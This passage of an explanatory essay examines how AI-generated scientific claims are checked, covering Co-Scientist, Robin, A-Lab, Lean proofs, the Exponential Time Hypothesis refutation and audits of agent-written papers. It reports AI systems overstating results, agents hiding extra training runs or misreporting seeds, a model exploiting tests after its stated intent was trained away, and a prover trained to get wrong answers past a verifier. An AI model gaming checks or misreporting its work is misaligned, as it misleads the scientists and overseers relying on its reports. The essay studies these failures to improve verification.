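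These tests were only partly independent. Outsiders took part, but the developer helped design the study and interpret the results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs most of its authors. Other authors work at Stanford, a hospital in Houston and a company called Sequome, and another company, Signios Biosciences, helped with the laboratory work.

The cell tests were not blinded either, although the team blinded the experts who compared Co-Scientist's written hypotheses with those of other AI models. Gottweis and colleagues thought blinding did not apply to the cell tests because an automated instrument took the readings. Automation removes one source of bias, but people still choose which runs to repeat and which readings to exclude.

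The KIRA6 result shows why the threshold matters. Researchers often describe a drug's strength by the concentration that inhibits cells by half, so a lower number means a stronger drug. For KIRA6 this was 10 nM in one leukaemia line and 180 nM in non-cancerous cells, an 18-fold difference that the paper highlights. In the other three leukaemia lines it was 144, 870 and 1,750 nM, so two of the four lines were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells. The paper gives all five numbers, but whether they amount to a success depends on what the team would have counted as a success beforehand.

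Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested making certain cells at the back of the eye clear away more debris, and listed 30 drugs that might do this. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that they tested the top five and found a compound called Y-27632 the most promising. They then tested ten drugs from a second list Robin made, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), FutureHouse's announcement, reports that the first round also covered ten drugs, so the total was either 15 or 20.

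FutureHouse's researchers ran the experiments and Robin analysed the data, so the producer also did the checking. The analysis took a good deal of judgement, because an instrument measured the cells one by one and the analyst had to draw boundaries separating healthy single cells from debris, clumps and dead cells. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of test particles 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports that Robin's figure is 1.89 in the later version of the study.

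Both analyses found an increase, but a company relying on the first figure would have greatly overestimated it. Repeating the experiment in another laboratory might not have revealed the problem if Robin had analysed the new data in the same way. The written prediction should therefore specify the analysis as well as the threshold, or somebody outside the project should analyse the raw data.

### A test that could not tell two answers apart

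At A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix and heat powders while software plans the recipes and identifies the products. In 2023 its developers, working with Google DeepMind, announced that the lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 58 attempts over 17 days, Chemistry World reports. No outside laboratory took part, and the same automated system made the samples and classified each attempt as a success or failure.

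It judged success by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the atoms in a crystal and form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software calculates the pattern a proposed structure should produce, then adjusts the structure's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit does not prove that the structure is right, because another structure, or a mixture of known materials, may fit just as well.

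Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked A-Lab's results compound by compound. The team, from Princeton and University College London, had no part in A-Lab. It had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, so its data were less precise than the originals. A-Lab's developers had classed 36 products as full successes, including two that needed human help, and the team found errors in the analysis of 35 of them. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fit the data very poorly. The team concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

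The most common error, in 24 cases, concerned the arrangement of the atoms. A-Lab's predicted compounds often had two metals in a regular arrangement, while chemists already knew versions with the same metals mixed at random. For a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the regular arrangement should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacked this peak and matched a long-studied family of mixed oxides.

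In other cases X-rays could hardly have settled the question. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that a compound containing both gives almost the same pattern whether the two elements are arranged regularly or at random, and the random version was already known. Sending coded samples to an outside laboratory would not have helped if it had used only the same X-ray method. Before agreeing to a test, the parties need to ask what else could produce a positive result and whether the test could rule it out.

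Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, initially replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. A formal correction followed in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's science magazine, Helix (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

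They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 claimed successes, including some where the product made up less than half of the sample. They judged the other four inconclusive and removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. These changes lowered the success rate from 71 per cent to 63 per cent, or 36 of 57 targets.

The correction withdraws the claim to have discovered materials new to science, but it still counts most of the syntheses as successes, which Leeman and colleagues had disputed. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, which makes it more credible than the first. But the developers did it themselves using the old X-ray data, so it is not an independent test. In a stronger test, another laboratory would remake a sample of the compounds and examine them with a second method that can distinguish the predicted structures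 from the known ones.

### What a positive result supports

A positive result supports a claim only about the treatment, effect and system tested. Robin had proposed measuring how well cells take up fragments of photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eye, but the team used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. The experiment shows that ripasudil makes cultured cells take up more beads, not that it helps people keep their sight. FutureHouse's 2026 update adds tests on human retinal stem cells, which brings the evidence closer to the disease. In a summary from Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that the drug still needs further preclinical tests and clinical trials.

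Binimetinib, one of Co-Scientist's successes, inhibited three of the four leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nM. However, an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug earlier in the disease, when it might work better, but the cell tests do not show whether it would.

A drug can also work for a different reason from the one the AI system gave. To investigate how Y-27632 worked, Robin proposed measuring gene activity in treated cells. The activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats, rose threefold. This could explain why the cells took up more beads, or it could result from the increased uptake. Ghareeb and colleagues say further work is needed to determine whether any treatment that increases uptake would cause the same changes. One way to test the explanation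 would be to disable ABCA1 and see whether the drug still increases uptake.

Interpretation was also the weak point of Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific that reads papers and analyses data sets supplied by scientists. In *Kosmos* (2025), scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79.4 per cent of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent for statements based on data analysis and 82.1 per cent for those based on the literature, but only 57.9 per cent (11 of 19) for those that combined evidence into an interpretation. With so few statements of that last kind, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. Even so, the result suggests that checkers who confirm a system's calculations should still be cautious about accepting its explanation of them.

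Most of this checking involved data and papers rather than new laboratory work, and not all the checkers were outsiders. The paper credits ten people with evaluating Kosmos's output. One of them supervised the project, and four had helped supply or prepare data. The paper also presents seven discoveries, three of which match other researchers' findings that Kosmos had not looked up. The six people who evaluated the discoveries had all helped provide the data and design the case studies. They knew the data well, which makes a careful check easier, but they stood to gain if the discoveries held up.

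An assay can test whether a drug works, but checking whether the idea is new also requires a literature search. Binimetinib had already been tested in a trial in leukaemia patients. Researchers had also explored KIRA6's target in leukaemia, though not with that drug, according to Co-Scientist's own output. Robin's search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 could increase uptake in retinal cells.

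Another of Co-Scientist's tests avoided some of these problems. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered how some pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the result. They asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. The system's answer could not have influenced the experiments, because the researchers had already done them. But the people who wrote the question knew the answer, and their wording may have pointed the system towards it. A stricter test would have someone who did not know the answer write the question.

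### More candidates than laboratories can test

A computer can produce another hypothesis in minutes, but how long it takes to test depends on the cells or chemical reactions involved. In the drug-combination tests, the leukaemia cells spent 72 to 96 hours with the drugs before anyone could read the result, while oncologists needed only about three hours to review the candidates and choose which to test. A-Lab's robots ran 21 experiments a day, or about six for each target over the 17 days, but human experts took much longer to identify the products correctly. Clinical trials are slower still. Developing a new drug in the United States takes more than a decade and costs over $1 billion, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*.

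Scientists test only what seems worth the expense. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that they are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect a result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the biggest question that the coming wave of AI-generated ideas raises for policymakers and science funders.

If AI speeds up the earlier stages of research but testing does not keep pace, untested hypotheses will pile up. The backlog may consist mostly of ideas that nobody should test, so its growth is not necessarily a loss. But a laboratory cannot always identify those ideas without testing them, so somebody has to choose which hypotheses to test.

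### How the choice of candidates changes the hit rate

The hit rate, the share of tested candidates that succeed, depends on who chose the candidates. Suppose an AI system lists 100 drugs, of which ten work. Experts pick 20 for testing, including eight of the ten that work. If the laboratory makes no mistakes, it reports a hit rate of 40 per cent. The rate for the AI system's full list is 10 per cent, and the difference is due to the experts' selection.

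Shortlisting is still a sensible use of a laboratory. Suppose the test detects 80 per cent of the drugs that work and wrongly passes 5 per cent of those that do not. Testing all 100 would produce on average 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the positive results would be wrong. Testing only the shortlist would produce on average 6.4 true positives and 0.6 false ones, reducing the share of wrong results to less than one in ten. Shortlisting therefore makes each positive result more trustworthy, but it makes the hit rate a poor guide to the system's other suggestions.

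In Co-Scientist's first leukaemia test, three of five drugs worked, a hit rate of 60 per cent, but oncologists had chosen those five from a list of 30. The rate for the whole list could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the 25 untested drugs works, to 93 per cent, if they all do. The experts had also favoured drugs with some earlier evidence to support them. When the team asked for drugs without such evidence, one out of three worked. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but one would expect a lower hit rate from less familiar candidates.

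Choosing the best drug after the test introduces a further bias. Suppose ten drugs all increase uptake by 50 per cent, and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will appear to increase uptake by about 65 per cent. Ripasudil was the best of ten, so its measured effect may be somewhat too high even in the human analysis. Retesting the top drug on fresh samples would remove this bias, provided the team reports the second result whatever it is.

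A developer who wants a high hit rate can train or instruct the system to suggest close relatives of drugs that already work. Ripasudil blocks the same protein as Y-27632, which had succeeded in Robin's first round, so a specialist might have expected ripasudil to work too. A principal can allow for this by asking specialists, before the test, how likely each candidate is to succeed. The principal can also have the laboratory test some of the specialists' own suggestions and a few random picks from the AI system's full list, all under coded labels. The random picks can be used to estimate the hit rate for the whole list, and the specialists' suggestions show how well people would have done without the system.

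## Human reproduction from code, explanations and proofs

A person can check a claim about a training method or a theorem without a laboratory, by reproducing the result. The strength of this evidence depends on what the person starts from. Someone who reruns the producer's code repeats any mistake in it, while someone who has only the written explanation must follow the reasoning. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof, but a person still has to confirm that the program checked the right statement.

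### Rerunning the analysis

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested how well researchers rerun published analyses with and without AI. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 people, ranging from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published study in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two extra tests of the findings. The organisers had already rerun the chosen results. Each event included two studies with coding errors that the organisers had found earlier but not disclosed.

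Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the code or data, so they uploaded the files to ChatGPT and followed its instructions.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 31 of 33 (94%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
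| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the numbers about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could change the result, such as a wrongly defined variable. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 5 per cent of the time, or less than 1 per cent after adjusting for differences between events and teams. Relying too much on ChatGPT might explain the gap, although AI-assisted teams that used it more found more errors than those that used it less. This difference among AI-assisted teams could easily be chance.

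The study's estimates imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78 per cent of the known errors, compared with an average of 85 per cent across all three groups. Nearly all the human-only teams could reproduce the published numbers from the code, so a successful rerun is weak evidence that the code is correct.

If a team like these checked every output and caught 22 per cent of overclaims, the penalty for a caught overclaim would have to be about 3.5 times the gain to deter overclaiming. Checkers who are paid to find errors might do better. Brodeur and colleagues paid nobody and offered every participant co-authorship whatever the team achieved. They acknowledge that this may have reduced effort. But it also removed a reason to cheat, which mattered because they had to trust the AI-led teams' statements that nobody had looked at the code.

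The study used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are long out of date, and Brodeur and colleagues already regarded 37 per cent as a lower bound on what AI could do. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well today's AI systems can reproduce studies. The cost of human reruns is more likely to remain a problem. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average of $365 per study across ten economics journals, about 24 times the cost of writing a paper with The AI Scientist.

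### Re-deriving the conclusion

Re-derivation tests the explanation instead of the code. If the principal only asks an expert to read the explanation and judge whether it is sound, the expert can easily miss a bad step when they know where the argument is going. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof says that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. The claim is true, but the factorisation is wrong, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

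In a stricter test, the principal first saves a dated copy of the explanation, so the producer cannot change the text when a reader gets stuck. The principal then deletes the conclusion and anything that gives it away, and turns the claim into a question, such as "For which values of x is the expression never negative?"

The explanation and the question go to someone who knows the subject but has not seen the result. This reader cannot consult the AI system that wrote the explanation, because its answers could fill gaps, and the reader would then be testing a better explanation than the one submitted. Using the faulty factorisation, the reader would answer that x must be at least 1, or exactly −1. This does not match the claim, so the principal learns that something is wrong.

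Now suppose the explanation gives the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and adds that a square is never negative, so the sign depends only on x + 1. The reader answers that x must be at least −1. The principal then poses a variant, such as the same question about x³ − 2x² − 4x + 8, which equals (x − 2)²(x + 2), so x must be at least −2. The principal needs a way to find that answer without relying on the explanation, and a graph would be enough here.

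Passing the variant is stronger evidence that an explanation is sound than reaching the original conclusion, because the text does not contain the variant's answer. Suppose readers reach the original conclusion 90 per cent of the time with a sound explanation and 60 per cent with a faulty one, since even a faulty text leads them towards it. On the variant, suppose the rates are 80 and 20 per cent. If half of all explanations are sound, a correct answer to the original question raises the probability that this one is sound from 50 to 60 per cent. A correct answer to the variant alone would raise it to 80 per cent.

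For an experimental claim, the variant is a prediction. The paper on the four-point gain might attribute it to the new method spending less time on questions the model already answers correctly. A reader who accepts this explanation would predict that the gain remains when both methods train for equally long. If the gain came from extra training time instead, it will disappear. The principal has to pay for a training run to test the prediction, so variants are much more expensive for experiments than for mathematics.

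A very capable reader can spoil the test by repairing the argument without noticing. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn the faulty proof above into a formal one, it used the correct factorisation and returned a valid proof. To detect such repairs, the principal can ask readers to write down every step they had to add, and give the same questions to equally competent people who have not seen the explanation. If eight out of ten readers solve the variant with the explanation and seven out of ten solve it without, the explanation has contributed little.

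The variant also helps with the verifier's dilemma. A checker can write "sound" without reading anything, but usually cannot answer a new question correctly that way. The principal can pay for correct answers, so the incentive to work does not disappear when errors become rare. But someone has to supervise the test, because a checker could ask an AI model for the answer. A correct answer also shows only that the checker can use the method, and the checker may still have missed an error elsewhere in the paper.

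A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on an early manuscript of a famous proof in 1985, until he felt that he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow could not give any. He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. Someone in his position in 1985 could have certified the proof but might well have failed if asked to prove a variant of the result.

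### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can be clear and convincing without describing how the AI system got its result. The system may have tried many things, kept what worked and written the reasons afterwards. Training also rewards explanations that readers accept, and readers may prefer a neat story to an accurate one. In the work by Baker and colleagues mentioned earlier, a model kept exploiting the tests after training had removed the intention to do so from its written reasoning.

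A system's explanation may differ from the reasoning it used. This need not matter for a theorem, since a valid proof is valid however the system found it. It matters more for experiments, where the explanation may leave out the real cause of a result, such as extra training time, and when a principal wants to know whether to trust the system on other problems. A re-derivation can show that the explanation supports the conclusion, but only the trace can show whether the system used that reasoning.

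In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write solutions that people could check more easily. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct. The prover earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

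As Kirchner and colleagues' training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. So the same training setup can produce explanations that inform readers or mislead them, depending on what it rewards. The model trained for legibility improved only about half as much in accuracy as one trained for correct answers alone, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason not to train for legibility unless customers demand it.

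Legibility was still a problem two years later, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts by its models in October 2026. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) reports that most were hard to read even for experts. Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a clearer version of one proof and got one. Dividing the work this way avoids the loss of accuracy, because the model that finds the proof does not also have to write it clearly. But the second model may change the argument while rewriting it, so somebody has to check the new version too.

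### What a proof assistant guarantees

A proof assistant removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof. In Lean, the one that AI developers use most for this purpose, the author writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms under fixed rules. An AI system can use any method to search for the proof, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. The principal can also run the kernel directly instead of trusting a checker to do the work.

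A checker should still make sure that a finished Lean proof contains no "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing step, and no axioms added by the author. Lean itself can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how two of Lean's ways of running a program gave different answers. Trail of Bits combined them into a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

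Gasarch worries less about such bugs than about people or AI systems translating a theorem into Lean incorrectly. Lean then certifies a theorem that differs, sometimes only slightly, from the one in the paper. For example, Lean's standard library sets the lowest value of an empty set of real numbers to 0, whereas a mathematician would say that no such value exists, so a theorem about "the lowest value" may appear to hold where the paper's claim has no meaning. A statement can also contain conditions that contradict each other, such as a number being both above 3 and below 2. Because no such number exists, Lean will accept any conclusion about it.

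Even when the theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, the proof may be different. Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI system asked for a Lean proof keeps revising it until Lean accepts it, and Lean does not compare the proof with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system succeeds by finding another one. Lean's acceptance then shows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's reasoning is right.

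They found such mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. GPT-6 Astra found each mismatch in just over three minutes when asked to look for them, but confirming them by hand took far longer.

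Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean proof gives no assurance about the written proof, though they do not say that the written proof is wrong. Scientific American reported that Lean certification "all but guarantees" the proof's correctness. That is fair as a claim about the theorem, if its formal statement is right, but readers who want to reuse an estimate from the paper still have to check it themselves.

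Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This worst-case result does not show how often real papers cause trouble. Software might handle most statements well but could not guarantee that it had handled all of them.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 went through all these kinds of checking in public. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes every clause true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. More precisely, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs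 at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. The AI's algorithm takes about 2^(n × r(n)) steps, where r(n) is at most a constant times log log n/√(log n). This bound eventually falls below any fixed c as n grows, but it shrinks very slowly. Without the constant, and with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation.

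Someone had to read the Lean proof's statement before relying on the proof. Lean can easily prove that a function exists which gives the right answer for every formula, because this does not depend on how long the function takes to compute. The statement therefore has to describe an algorithm and count its steps. The order of its words also matters. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. A separate algorithm for each value of c is enough to refute the original, while refuting the "uniform" version requires a single algorithm that gets below every c. OpenAI's single algorithm refutes both, but a proof that supplied a different algorithm for each c might refute only the original.

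A day after the announcement, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound is weaker than the paper's but still enough to refute the hypothesis. He did not judge the proof itself and did not need to, because Lean checks the steps. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound beats trying every possibility only on formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so this version gives no speed-up in practice.

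Other researchers soon produced proofs that were easier to follow. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one that put simplicity ahead of the best bound, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites another from November, which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass call elementary. These proofs are stronger evidence of understanding than a reader's report that OpenAI's paper looks right, because the researchers had to decide which parts of the argument were essential and make a simpler version work. They all knew the answer and could read the original, so these were not blind re-derivations. But a mistake in OpenAI's paper would not automatically carry over into a proof that takes a different route.

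Fortnow had not verified the proof himself when he wrote that post, yet he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Other experts also rely on Lean before they understand a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that OpenAI's proof of a theorem he had long hoped to prove is correct, partly because he has heard of a Lean version. He expects to need time to digest the proof. This is reasonable if somebody has checked the formal statement, but if every expert assumes that another has done so, the statement may go unread.

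The refutation got this much attention because hundreds of results depended on the hypothesis, and anyone who found an error in such a famous claim would have gained a reputation. OpenAI also asked outside experts to organise the checking. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. For this result, OpenAI worked with Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams. A producer choosing its own checkers raises the same concern as a polluting plant choosing its auditor, but here anyone could run the Lean proof or publish an objection. A minor theorem among the other manuscripts would attract far fewer readers.

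### What the theorem changes

A correct proof can still lead people to wrong conclusions about its consequences. After the hypothesis was proved false, a *WIRED* headline called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Researchers had shown that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true. Disproving it removed the support for those results but did not make the problems easy. As Computational Complexity points out, the new algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

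*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old results need only a small change. It replaces ETH with a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, which is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. OpenAI's algorithm does not violate this hypothesis, because its exponent is only slightly smaller than n and eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) as n grows.

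Researchers proved the older results by translating any 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem, so that a fast algorithm for that problem would also solve 3-SAT quickly. If the new instance has size n of about s², an algorithm that solves it in 2^(n^0.4) steps would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.8), which the weaker hypothesis rules out. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, and the weaker one rules out an exponent of n^(1/2−ε), which is almost the same.

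Some differences do matter. The new framework cannot detect logarithmic factors in the exponent, so several sharper results lose precision. The weaker hypothesis is unproved and could also turn out to be false. None of this appears in the Lean proof, which establishes a precise result about one algorithm. People who knew the field had to do further work to judge what that result means for the rest of it.

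### One misreading, three tools

Not every result can go into Lean, and even simple facts can take a lot of work to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time. On paper this is too obvious to mention, but in Lean it requires a long construction. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) report that about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean versions. They propose checking AI results with several kinds of software and leaving questions of meaning to people.

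The claim in a paper is distinct from the artefact that the software is given, such as a Lean statement or a statistical script, and from the verdict that the software returns. A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but no tool can guarantee that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a statistical program will correctly analyse the wrong subset of the data if the script selects that subset.

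The procedure begins with a person stating the claims and what would confirm them. The AI system freezes the list, so that it cannot replace a difficult claim with an easier one, and writes a new version of each claim for every tool. It then translates each version back into a plain sentence, so that a reader can see, for example, that code which checked an identity only for a = 2 and b = 3 did not prove it in general. An auditor, which may be another AI system, compares the artefacts with the claims and changes one condition at a time. If a proof still works without a condition that ought to matter, the proof never used that condition. A person reviews the chosen interpretations, decides what to do about each mismatch and accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

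Eigner and colleagues tried the tool stage on two short claims, one of which was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for nonnegative x is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. When the system tested both readings, Wolfram Language and Lean each refuted the exact one and proved the rounded one, while MATLAB found the right value but could not prove that it was the maximum. Only the author can say which reading was meant. An AI system aiming for a high success rate would have had a reason to choose the rounded reading and not mention the other.

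The example only illustrates the procedure. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on it, and they have not measured how many mismatches the procedure catches or how much human time it takes. They also acknowledge a weakness in their version, which is that the same AI system writes the artefacts for all the tools, the back-translations and the audit. If the system misreads a claim, it may make the same mistake in all three versions, and the tools' results will then agree about the wrong claim. Writing each version separately prevents code from being copied between tools, but the same system still interprets the claim each time. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer.

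A principal could measure how well such a reviewer does by planting errors in the formal statements. The principal can easily alter a statement by changing "four derivatives" to "five", dropping a condition or swapping the order of "for every" and "there exists". If the altered statement is still provable, Lean will accept a proof of it, so the reviewer can find the change only by comparing the statement with the paper.

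## External audit for unintended optimisation

An external auditor examines how an agent got its result, and also whether the code reproduces it and the explanation is coherent. Those last two checks alone may not reveal that the agent trained ten models and reported only one. In the four-point example, the auditor tries to find out whether anything other than the new training method raised the score from 71 to 75 per cent. This requires the paper, the code, the data and the agent's trace, as well as an auditor who, unlike the old auditors in Gujarat, does not depend on the producer for future work.

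### Auditing the four-point gain

Suppose the paper reports one training run of each method and says that both runs took equally long and that neither model had seen the test questions. The auditor copies these claims into a list before opening the logs, because a list made from the logs would omit whatever the logs omit. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one agent working from the logs counted 41 runs out of 41 when four planned runs were missing.

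The auditor then traces each number to the log entry for the model, the questions and the run that the paper describes.

Next, the auditor compares the description of the method with the code. The auditor would see from the scoring script that it drops blank answers, and from the training settings whether the new method ran for longer than the old one. Lee and colleagues' judge found such mismatches in 90 of 135 agent-written papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples from the same set, including a paper that reports 400 passes through the training data where the logs show 320, and one that reports ten seeds where the agent ran nine.

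To look for leaks, the auditor searches the training data for the test questions, including reworded copies. Say that 120 of the 1,000 questions turn up in extra data that the agent downloaded for the new method. The auditor can score those questions separately:

| Test questions | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 120 found in the training data | 85 correct (71%) | 114 correct (95%) |
| 880 not found | 625 correct (71%) | 636 correct (72%) |
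| All 1,000 | 710 correct (71%) | 750 correct (75%) |

The new method gets 40 more questions right, but the model had already seen 29 of them. On questions it had not seen, the gain is little more than one point. Test scores can also leak into the agent's choice of method, so the auditor counts how often the agent looked at them before choosing.

The trace should list every training run the agent started, including the ones it abandoned. Because the producer supplies the trace, some runs may be missing, so the auditor can check it against the bill from the company that rents out the computers. If each run takes eight hours on one processor and the bill is for 88 hours, the agent did 11 runs' worth of training. If the paper accounts for only two, the missing nine could explain most of the gain. If the new method is no better than the old one and scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points,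 the best of ten runs will average about 74, which is about 3 points above the mean.

Finally, the auditor reruns the decisive comparison with equal training time, clean data and a corrected scoring script. The auditor chooses the number of seeds beforehand and reports all the results. With five runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true gain of four points would be clear. Detecting a true gain of one point as clearly would take 80 runs of each method, and the auditor may have to report that settling the question would take too many runs.

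The rerun comes last because it costs the most and the earlier steps may make it unnecessary. If the script's treatment of blank answers accounts for the whole gain, both models have 710 correct answers and no training is needed.

### Finding the run behind a number

Tracing numbers by hand is slow. Alfaqeeh and colleagues extracted 14,577 numerical claims from 99 of the agent-written papers, or about 147 per paper. At five minutes per claim, tracing one paper's numbers would take about 12 hours.

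A program can search the files for each value, but in the hand-labelled samples such a search accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. One paper gives an experimental result as 0.1000, a value that occurs 24 times in the agent's files, where the closest match is a configuration setting. Another reports a multiplier of 1.57, which appears in the files only as the duration of a step in seconds. Some mistakes favour the new method, such as when a paper credits it with the baseline model's score.

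Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the result files. It repeats the comparison with ten decoys, made by slightly changing the number's last digits. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if its labels match the paper's wording well enough and better than those of every decoy. Without the decoys, a wrong number could pass because it happened to be among similar results with plausible labels.

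Human labellers judged that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified came from the right source. However, the checker certified only about a third of all the numbers that came from the right source. More than half of the numbers it left uncertified in a fresh sample were fine, so an auditor who treated uncertified numbers as false would wrongly condemn a lot of honest work.

Claude Opus 5.5 made the opposite kind of mistake. Given the same evidence as the labellers, it accepted 95 per cent of the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that belonged to something else. On claims not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both the model and the checker accepted were correctly sourced. An auditor could accept such numbers and trace the others by hand, but a correctly sourced number may still be wrong, for example because the scoring script drops blank answers.

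### What traces and code add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much an auditor loses by seeing only the paper. They first looked for four faults in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

The systems worked on an invented task, so they could not have seen the answers in training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the correct label was "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

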